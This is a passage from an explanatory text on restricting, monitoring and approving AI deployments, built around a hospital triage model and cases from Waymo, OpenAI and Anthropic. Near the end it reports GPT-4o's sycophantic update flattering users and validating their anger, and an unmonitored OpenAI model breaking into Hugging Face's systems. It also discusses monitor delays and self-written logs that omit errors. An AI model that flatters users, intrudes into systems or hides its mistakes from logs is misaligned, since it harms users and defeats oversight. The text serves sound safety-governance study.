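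The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but the study included so few doctors that it could have missed a small one. Neither study covers people who have relied on AI for many years, or who have never done the work without it. Understaffing may be a bigger problem than lost skill. If the hospital reduced its nursing team when it installed the model, the remaining nurses could be as accurate as ever and still fall hours behind. Having them sort a full day's messages without the model every few months would keep them in practice and show whether there are still enough nurses.

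## Operating a system within restricted limits

If the hospital runs candidate C inside an operating envelope, the envelope has to compensate for the problems C showed in testing. The hospital should therefore use the test results to write it.

### Matching each limit to a test result

The table gives an example of each kind of limit for C. In these examples, C did worse on messages in Spanish, as in the earlier example, and the test included no replies to earlier messages.

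| Limit on | Rule for C | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nurses read all messages in Spanish | C missed 5 of 100 urgent messages in Spanish and 4 of the other 900 |
| Tasks | C sorts new messages but not replies | C's miss rate on replies is unknown |
| Actions | C may move a message up the queue, but may not answer or close it | A nurse still reads every missed message by the next day |
| Volume | C sorts only as many messages as nurses can check | An unchecked miss waits until the next day |
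| Conditions | C runs only when enough nurses are on duty | The check stops working if nurses fall behind |
| Duration | C stops after 30 days unless the hospital renews its approval | C may be worse than its test suggested |

A limit with no such reason may achieve little. For example, running C only in the daytime would help if C did worse on night-time messages or if fewer nurses were there at night to notice its mistakes. Otherwise, the limit would only reduce the number of messages C sorted.

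*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, gives a similar list for AI agents: which actions an agent may take, whether it can commit the organisation to anything, how fast it acts, how people can override it, how much each action affects later ones, and how tight its constraints are. The effect on later actions is easy to overlook. An agent that orders stock can cause a shortage weeks later, whereas C scores each message separately, so a mistake about one patient doesn't affect the next.

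They also argue that every limit needs a signal to measure, a threshold, an action to take when the signal crosses it, and a person responsible. A single serious breach might reduce what the agent may do, and repeated breaches would return the work to a more conservative method. If the risk stayed high, a person would have to authorise each commitment. A named person also has to approve the envelope.

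### Removing the failure or reducing exposure to it

Some limits, such as those on Spanish messages and on replies in the table, remove the situation in which the system failed. Others, such as those on volume and duration, leave the fault in place and only give it fewer chances to cause harm.

If nurses promptly read all the Spanish messages, C would miss about 0.4 urgent messages a day, going by its test results, instead of 0.9. Halving the number of messages C sorts would have nearly the same effect (0.45 a day), but C would be as likely as before to mishandle each message it still sorted. The hospital's gate limits the miss rate per message, so C would fail it at any volume. The harm would also double if the hospital later restored the full volume.

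A system may still fail the safety criteria after a restriction excludes the condition it failed on. Without the Spanish messages, C has four misses in 900, and the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is 1.01%, just over the allowed maximum. The hospital also chose this restriction after seeing where C had failed, which makes the remaining results look better than they should. The hospital needs to test the restricted version on new messages.

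The operator must also be able to tell in practice which messages fall outside the boundary. If the language-detection software misses one Spanish message in ten, C will still sort about one urgent Spanish message a day.

### The Simplex architecture

Something has to enforce the limits while a system runs. For machines, engineers have an established design called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. It lets a machine benefit from a controller that nobody can prove safe. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, explains the design, which works as follows:

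1. Engineers define the states that the machine may be in, for example with a maximum engine speed.
2. They build a simple controller by well-understood methods and prove that it is stable.
3. They work out the recovery region. This is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back to normal without breaking any limit on the way.
4. A complex controller, which may use neural networks, runs the machine most of the time.
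5. A monitor checks each command from the complex controller. If the machine might leave the recovery region as a result, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

To state the switching condition, write x for the machine's current state and u for the command. Engineers look for a function V, called a Lyapunov function, that never increases while the simple controller is in charge. They scale it so that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is permitted, and those states form the recovery region. The monitor then applies this rule:

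allow u if V(x′) ≤ 1 for every state x′ that the machine could reach before the next check; otherwise switch

The switch happens while the machine is still inside the recovery region, so the simple controller can keep it there. Switching at the limit would be too late. Foo compares this to braking just before a car hits a wall.

For a vehicle approaching a wall, the simple controller could just be full braking. A vehicle moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the monitor checks every T seconds and the vehicle can't speed up in between, the vehicle may continue only while its distance d from the wall satisfies

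d ≥ vT + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. With ten checks a second, it may travel another metre before the next check, so it must brake once it is less than 11 metres from the wall.

The monitor only has to check whether the machine could recover from a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the second one can stabilise.

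Sha's paper uses a simple model to argue against building several complex controllers and taking a majority vote. In the model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works 90% of the time. If three teams split the same effort, each program works 74% of the time and the majority is right 83% of the time. The 83% figure assumes that the programs' errors are independent, which no known method can ensure.

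The design has been popular with researchers who work on learned controllers. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues apply it to robots and vehicles that use deep learning. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that Lyapunov functions are hard to find for learned controllers, which is a good reason to base the recovery region on the simple controller instead.

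A monitor also needs reliable information about the machine's state. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw used Simplex to improve the vision system that located them. In trials, the new system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time and stopped cars whose location was too uncertain.

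Simplex is harder to apply to the hospital. Sha's example is a fast, unproven program that sorts a list. A simple program checks that the result is in order, and a slow, proven program redoes the work if it isn't. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Checking that a patient's message is routine means reading and understanding it, which is the same task that C got wrong. The hospital has no proven monitor, so it must measure how well its check works.

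### A factory with a classical controller in reserve

Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a system that follows a similar plan in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has used it in car-industry factories since 2023. AI models adjust settings on ten production lines, while a PID controller always runs in parallel. A PID controller is a standard device that corrects an error according to its size, duration and rate of change. The controller takes over if the model is unavailable or proposes a setting outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the model.

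Materials and equipment change, so the company often retrains its models. Each time, it trains several versions and tests the best one, which must beat the incumbent and meet fixed thresholds. About 78% of retrained models pass. When no model is good enough, the line defaults to the PID controller.

The company has also measured how much performance a line loses when it falls back from an AI model to the PID controller. On an index of how steadily a process stays within its specifications, where higher is better, the lines averaged 2.63 with no active control, 3.05 with the PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the AI models. The PID controller therefore provides roughly a third to a half of the AI models' improvement over no active control.

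Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the AI models. But the figures come from the company's own records, and the paper doesn't report how much of the time the fallback PID controller was in charge. If it often was, the fallback may explain the lack of incidents more than the models do.

### A robot with no safe action

A robot may have to use a fallback many times during one task. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a robot that considers 8 or 16 possible movements at a time. Fixed rules remove any that would cause a collision, exceed a joint's range or break another limit, and a learned model ranks the rest. One rule requires that the robot can still brake safely after the movement, much as Simplex requires that recovery stays possible.

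If the rules remove every movement, the robot works through four steps until one succeeds:

1. It stops, using a braking movement that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It backs up to the last position where it had a permitted movement.
3. It generates more possible movements, over a shorter period, and checks them.
4. It asks a person to take control remotely.

The researchers tested the design in 600 simulated trials of each set-up. The last column of the table is the collision rate divided by the completion rate.

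| Set-up | Tasks completed | Trials with a collision | Trials with a fallback | Collisions per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 54% | 18% | 0% | 33 |
| Safety rules only | 55% | 4% | 11% | 7 |
| Safety rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% | 5 |
| Safety rules and random choice | 31% | 7% | 12% | 23 |

Collisions still happened under the safety rules because the rules cover only the hazards in the robot's model of its surroundings. A transparent obstacle that a sensor can't detect, for instance, would be missing from that model.

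A collision rate alone can mislead, because a robot that never moved would have no collisions. The random robot collided in 7% of trials, far less often than the robot without safety rules, but it completed only 31% of its tasks.

### Why the fallback rate belongs next to the accident rate

Suppose that a fallback is in charge for a share f of the time. The overall accident rate is then

a = (1 − f) × aₛ + f × a_f

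where aₛ is the accident rate when the system is in charge and a_f is the rate when the fallback is. Take a system that causes one accident in every 100 hours of control and a fallback that causes none. If the fallback is in charge 90% of the time, the operator will record one accident per 1,000 hours. If the operator later widens the envelope so that the fallback runs only 10% of the time, the record will rise to nine accidents per 1,000 hours, although the system itself hasn't changed.

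Publishing f along with a shows readers how much of the safety comes from the fallback and how much of the service reaches users. A rising f suggests that the main model no longer suits its inputs, so SE-ML recommends logging each fallback and what triggered it.

The rate at which people have to intervene is worth reporting separately, because they may not be ready in time. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite research on highly automated inland vessels, where people could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified situations. At 5 metres per second, a vessel would travel over 100 metres in that time. In another study they cite, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Christensen and colleagues therefore had an AI model choose a cautious manoeuvre, such as holding position,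 to keep the vessel safe until the operator took control.

### Limits on self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars call the operating envelope an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places and other conditions in which the automated system is designed to drive. California requires manufacturers to define this domain when they apply for a permit to deploy, according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the types of road and the areas in which its driverless taxis may operate.

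When a car can't safely continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, normally stopped, that makes a crash less likely. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but a car with a serious fault may not get that far.

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving in 2026 after a series of failures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes six incidents in April in which its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25 with an updated version.

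The problem came back within five months. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it showed that it had corrected the fault. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where they had been open to its cars. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

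A car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The weak point was lifting the first restriction, because the new software had not fixed the fault. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had installed a fix. A restriction should therefore stay in place until new tests show that the repair works.

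A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Cars that avoid freeways spend more time on streets with pedestrians and school buses, while no collisions or injuries were reported from the closed-lane incidents that led to the latest recall. The freeway ban may still be right, because a car at freeway speed could kill several road workers, but the decision should account for the change in risk on other roads.

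Waymo's interim response to flooding only reduced its cars' exposure to it. On April 20, an empty car detected possible floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. A letter from NHTSA (2026) describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one. Until the permanent remedy was in place, a car that met an unexpected flood could still have driven into it.

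Stopping can also cause harm. In November, several Waymo cars couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A single stopped car may be in a minimal risk condition, but a fleet that stops in the same storm can block a city's streets, perhaps including the routes that ambulances need.

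### Sending flagged requests to an earlier model

A company that offers a language model can apply limits to each request. A separate program, usually called a classifier, checks requests for signs of danger and sends suspicious ones to a different model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with this arrangement in February 2026. Requests that its monitors flagged as a cybersecurity risk could go to the earlier GPT-5.2 instead.

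This resembles Simplex, with the classifier as the monitor and the earlier model as the fallback. But nobody has proved the earlier model safe, and the company relies on it being less able to help with a cyberattack. An earlier model is a sensible fallback when the danger comes from the new model's abilities, but it may be a poor one when the danger is a wrong answer, because it could make more mistakes.

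The classifier also makes errors. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, and the new model would still receive 100 dangerous ones. About 92% of the requests sent to the earlier model would be harmless, and the users who sent them would get weaker service.

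SE-ML advises building the routing rules in ordinary software instead of leaving the routing to the model, so that the results are predictable and people can audit them. Users should probably also be able to see when a request goes to another model. Otherwise, a programmer might mistake the older model's answer for the best the newer one can do.

### Candidate C with a nurse check

The hospital could have a nurse promptly skim every message that C marks as routine. We leave aside the other limits and assume that C's true miss rate is 1.6%, its upper bound.

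| Share of C's misses that the nurse catches | Urgent messages still missed per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 48 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 24 |
| 90% | 0.16 | About 5 |

The difference between the last two rows matters because people and models may miss the same messages. Both could overlook a patient who mentions a tight chest in the middle of a question about parking. Suppose nurses who skim quickly catch 90% of all urgent messages. The ten they miss each day could include all of C's 1.6 misses or none of them. The hospital therefore can't assume that nurses will catch 90% of C's misses, and has to test the nurses on messages that C got wrong.

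The hospital already has nine urgent messages that C missed. It could mix them with a normal day's routine messages and ask nurses who haven't seen them before to check them all at their usual speed. C with the nurse check is a new system, the seventh that the hospital has tested on the same 1,000 urgent messages, so with the Bonferroni correction it may miss at most two. The nurses must therefore catch at least seven of the nine. A check that catches 90% of C's misses on average would pass about 95% of the time, while one that catches half would pass only 9% of the time.

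If the combination passed, the hospital would no longer be running a system that had failed the gate. But C would still have failed alone, so the hospital could use it only with the nurse check. Even on a busy day, it couldn't drop the check without first switching to another fallback.

If C flags 300 messages a day, checking the other 1,700 takes about 4.7 hours at ten seconds each, or 28 hours at a minute each. A faster check is likely to miss more, and a slower one delays the response. If nurses found 90% of C's misses but took more than an hour, and each delay did a tenth as much harm as a miss, the daily harm would be equivalent to 0.3 missed messages instead of 0.16. The check also must not take time away from reading the messages C has flagged as urgent.

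If the check catches only half of C's misses, the arrangement does less harm than nurses working alone when the nurses would read 10% of urgent messages late (0.8 against 1.2 a day, using the earlier estimates). If they would read only 4% late, working alone does less harm (0.6 a day). The decision depends more on how quickly the nurses can work without C when the check is weaker.

The hospital also needs a rule for stopping C early. Nurses read the remaining messages properly the next day, so they can count the misses that the quick check overlooked as well as those it caught. Suppose the hospital stops C if it counts 12 or more misses in a week, including any the nurses corrected. If C's true miss rate were 1%, this rule would stop it in about 5% of weeks. If the rate were 2%, the rule would have about a 74% chance of stopping C in the first week. That chance would fall to about 5% if the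 hospital counted only the misses found by the quick check, and the check caught half of them.

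## Human approval, exceptions and records

Running C with a nurse check requires approval from a senior person, who accepts the risk of using C at all, and from nurses, who check its verdicts every day. The senior person signs off once and has time to study the evidence, but a mistake affects every patient until somebody reverses it. A nurse's review affects only one message, but there are 1,700 messages a day, and nurses get tired and fall behind.

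Neither approval can replace the other, because a director's signature doesn't help C catch more emergencies, and a nurse who checks a message hasn't agreed that the hospital should be using C.

### What an exception should contain

The hospital needs an exception only if C with the nurse check fails the gate. This is the seventh system tested on the same 1,000 urgent messages, so it may miss at most two. Suppose the nurses catch only five of the nine messages that C missed. The system then misses four and fails. Suppose also that the supplier has retired the cautious model, so the hospital has no earlier version that passes.

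This is a narrow failure, since four misses would have been few enough if the hospital had tested only one system. The hospital might reasonably go ahead, with a written exception like this:

| Part of the exception | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Failed test | C with the nurse check missed 4 of 1,000 urgent messages, and the limit was 2 |
| Evidence for going ahead | It would miss about 0.4 urgent messages a day (0.9 at the upper bound), while nurses working alone did harm equivalent to 1.2 in a measured week |
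| Limits | C sorts new messages only and may not answer or close any, and a nurse checks every message it marks as routine |
| Approver | The medical director, by name |
| Expiry | 30 days after approval |
| Conditions that end it early | C makes 12 or more misses in a week, the supplier changes C, too few nurses are available for the check, or another system passes the gate |

The approver should not be the manager who owns the product. That manager probably chose C, would be embarrassed to withdraw it, and doesn't treat the patients whose messages it misses. CDDO's operating model for British public bodies makes a senior responsible owner accountable for the decision to go live, while the product owner only prepares that decision.

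However, the same model makes the product owner accountable for the service's risk tier, which leaves a gap. A service that sorts cases by priority belongs in the third of four tiers, where it must be at least 92% accurate and needs approval from a departmental board. The second tier requires at least 85% accuracy, and some common types of service in it need no board review. A product owner who chose the lower tier could avoid much of the scrutiny without asking anyone for an exception. Someone independent should confirm both the tier and the launch.

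The expiry date should allow enough time to collect useful evidence. In 30 days the hospital will receive about 3,000 urgent messages. If the arrangement misses 20 or fewer, the hospital can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. An arrangement with a true miss rate of 0.5% has about a 92% chance of meeting that threshold. The medical director would then have a much better basis for the next decision than the original nine misses. An exception that renews automatically unless somebody objects has the same flaw as the keep rule.

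An exception should end before its expiry date if events undermine the reasons for granting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, for example by further training that changed what the model can do or by a serious incident.

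Under CDDO's model, a change of approver is a reason to pause a service if the new senior responsible owner doesn't get a proper handover within ten working days. Otherwise the service could keep running on the authority of someone who has left, when nobody still there has accepted the risk. Waivers provided for in law, such as those for US federal agencies, have their own rules.

### Who can refuse at Anthropic and OpenAI

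Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, puts the main decisions into risk reports, which cover all the company's public models and some internal ones. A report goes through four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
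3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it has been made, but they must approve the report if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the closest the policy comes to an exception, since Anthropic would be accepting that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. Extra approval makes sense here because the argument is convenient for a company that wants to launch.

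The phrase "major role" is the weak point. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose decision needs checking may also decide whether the extra check applies. Anthropic has some protection against this, because at least 200 employees see the full report and staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to a board member.

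Outside review may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. A separate outside review checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

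Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines models that might help cause severe harm, such as a biological attack. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of use. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

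| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What gets approved | A report on several models, every three to six months | Each deployment that the framework covers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Role of the safety staff | The officer shares the decision | The advisory group makes a recommendation |
| Role of the board | Told afterwards, but must approve if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role | May review and reverse a decision |

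Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger as written because its officer takes part in the decision, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can overrule them. OpenAI does document the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, so there would be evidence if a leader ignored a warning. The board can reverse a decision, but this power is less useful after a launch, when people may already depend on the model.

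OpenAI's rules may soon change. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### A warning that had no formal weight

Approval procedures for severe risks don't help with other kinds of problem. In April 2025, ten days after revising its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

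OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the results of the standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the expert testers' impressions alone. It launched the update and later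 called that decision "the wrong call".

The withdrawal took several days:

- The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday.
- By Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
- On Monday it began returning to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because a sudden switch might have caused new problems.

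The quick change to the instructions gave some protection during the slower rollback. OpenAI went back to a version it knew from use, but this wasn't a validated rollback in the sense used here, because the company was only then adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

This update needed no exception, because it had not failed any test that could block it. Testers had noticed a real problem, but the approval process did not require their warning to be weighed against good scores. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company has since withheld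 a model.

A tester with this power could hold up a good update because they dislike its new tone, and an impression is hard to check. To address this, the hospital could let any nurse who tests C record a written concern. The concern wouldn't block C automatically, but the medical director would have to answer it before signing, even if C's scores were good.

### Reviewers as a limited resource

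Once C is running, its safety depends on nurses having time to check its verdicts. Suppose one nurse checks the 1,700 messages that C marks as routine each day, at 20 seconds each, or 180 an hour. The nurse could check 1,980 in an 11-hour shift, but would still fall behind whenever messages arrived faster than 180 an hour.

But patients don't write at an even rate. Suppose 300 of these messages arrive every hour from 8 a.m. to 11 a.m., and 100 an hour from then until 7 p.m. The nurse falls behind by 120 messages an hour in the morning and catches up by 80 an hour afterwards. The wait for a new message, in hours, is the number already waiting divided by 180.

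| Time | Messages waiting | Wait for a message that arrives now |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | 0 | None |
| 9:30 a.m. | 180 | 1 hour |
| 11:00 a.m. | 360 | 2 hours |
| 1:15 p.m. | 180 | 1 hour |
| 3:30 p.m. | 0 | None |

The 675 messages that arrive between 9:30 a.m. and 1:15 p.m., 40% of the total, each wait more than an hour, even though the nurse is idle for part of the afternoon. A second nurse working from 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. would prevent the backlog. The nurse could also check twice as fast, but would probably miss more.

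The hospital can predict late checks from the length of the queue. If the nurse can check μ messages an hour and each check must happen within T hours, a new message will be checked late whenever more than μ × T messages are already waiting. Here the limit is 180 × 1 = 180 messages. The queue reaches that limit at 9:30 a.m., an hour before any check is late, so the hospital has time to call for help.

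*Trust Is Not a Score* proposes a formal condition for AI agents. An agent may rely on human review only after its control software confirms that a qualified reviewer is available and that the queue is short enough to meet the deadline.

### When nobody reviews in time

A system needs a rule for what to do if reviewers miss the deadline. Zabolotnii proposes that it defer the action or stop, and never approve the action automatically. Automatic approval keeps work moving, but it removes the check when reviewers are overloaded.

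The proposed record distinguishes reviews that are pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for changes. A blank reviewer name never counts as approval. An approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw. For example, if a doctor approves a medication order prepared by an agent and the patient's list of medicines then changes, the doctor has to approve the order again.

At the hospital, automatic approval would mean leaving a message in the routine pile unchecked until the next day. This example uses C's upper-bound rate of 1.6 missed urgent messages a day and a check that catches 90% of them. As before, it assumes that a delay of more than an hour does a tenth as much harm as a miss, and that the misses are spread evenly over the messages.

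| What happens to the 40% of messages whose check would be late | Harm, in missed emergencies a day |
|---|---|
| A second nurse checks them on time | 0.16 |
| They stay in the queue and a nurse checks them late | 0.22 |
| They count as approved after an hour | 0.73 |

Checking a message late is only slightly worse than checking it promptly, but approving it automatically more than triples the harm. The hospital's software should therefore keep every message in the queue until someone checks it, however long the queue gets.

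An agent that can't get its medication order reviewed can hold the order and alert a doctor. But if the hospital stopped C at 9:30 a.m., nurses who were already behind would have to read everything without its help, so the rule would protect patients only if extra staff were on call.

The evidence for the rule is mostly this kind of reasoning. Zabolotnii tested the proposal on 24 invented episodes with 72 attempted actions. The proposal matched two AI judges' labels every time, but so did a more conventional design built for comparison.

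### Reviewers who agree too easily

A nurse who checks every message on time may still accept C's mistakes. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when they have enough information to see that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency in 27 radiologists. They classified breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

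| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had taken a course on AI and could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received only correct advice. After adjustment, the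 difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 28 points.

Both experiments included far more errors than reviewers would normally see. C's mistakes are rare, which may make them harder to notice. At a miss rate of 1.6%, only one or two of the 1,700 messages in the routine pile are urgent. A nurse who clicked "routine" every time without reading would be right about 99.9% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with C is not evidence that nurses are checking the messages.

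The hospital can measure how well the check works by planting messages with known answers. Each day it could add one message describing an emergency of a kind that C has missed, reworded so that the nurses don't recognise it and marked so that it never enters a patient's record. Nurses who catch 90% of such messages would find at least 24 of 30 in about 97% of months, while nurses who catch half would do so in fewer than one month in 1,000. If they found fewer than 24, the check would probably be weaker than the hospital had assumed. The test would add 30 checks to a month of 51,000.

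### Decision records and operating logs

The hospital needs a decision record of why a system is running and an operating log of what the system did.

| | Decision record | Operating log |
|---|---|---|
| When staff or software add to it | At each test, approval, exception or rollback | For every message |
| What it contains | All the candidates, their results, the reasons for rejecting them, the options considered, the approver and the expiry date | The time, the version of C, the message, C's verdict, the nurse's decision, any override and any switch to a fallback |
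| Question it answers | Who accepted this risk, and on what evidence? | What happened to this patient's message? |

The decision record should include the systems that failed. If it mentioned only C with the nurse check, a manager might later apply the single-system limit of four misses instead of two and conclude that the arrangement had passed.

The operating log has to identify the version of every part of the system. Suppose C misses 0.5% of urgent messages for ten days, the supplier updates it, and it misses 2% for the next twenty. The overall rate for the month is 1.5%, which is not the rate for either version. With version numbers in the log, the hospital can see that the update probably caused the problem and ask for the old version back.

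CDDO's operating model has a rule of "no silent updates". A public body must record every change to an AI model, even a change to its instructions, in a register of models and a log of decisions. If the supplier makes the change, the service pauses by default until staff have retested it. For a service in the highest risk tier, the senior responsible owner must also sign off before it restarts. Services in the top two tiers need a new certification every quarter.

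*Trust Is Not a Score* lists detailed entries for an operating log, including versions, times, the result of each required test, the reason for each step, whether the step needed a review and how the review ended. The log also includes a hash of the input, which is a short code computed from the data. Altered data would almost certainly produce a different code, so an investigator can use the hash to check that a stored message is the one the system received.

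### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The act contains three main duties on records:

- A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor how the system works in use.
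- The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.
- The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The act leaves most of the detail open but is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

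The duties were originally to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. A European hospital's deadline for a system like C would therefore depend on whether it counts as a medical device or only as a listed use.

Six months may be too short a time for the hospital to keep records. A patient whose message C missed might not learn until a year later that an earlier appointment would have changed the diagnosis, and by then the hospital could have deleted the evidence. But keeping patients' messages for longer increases the harm if somebody steals them. The hospital could compromise by deleting most routine entries after six months and keeping the decision records, the overrides and every known miss for several years.

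### What logs can't do

Logging C's verdicts doesn't prevent harm. If C marks a message about chest pain as routine, the log entry will look the same as the entries for 1,700 correct verdicts, and the hospital will learn of the mistake only when somebody reads the message. The log is useful because nurses read the messages the next day and supply the correct answers to compare with C's verdicts.

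Software can examine records as they arrive, but an alert comes after the event. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system checks everything the company's most capable models write during training, and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing work. A half-hour delay is short enough to stop a slow attack, but an agent could delete files or send a payment within seconds.

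Monitoring also has to be switched on. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. An organisation that decides how closely to monitor a system by forecasting its abilities will monitor it too little if the forecast is too low.

A system that writes its own log may also leave out its mistakes. The hospital can avoid this by keeping a separate record, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments. The hospital's message software, rather than C, would record which messages arrived and where they went.

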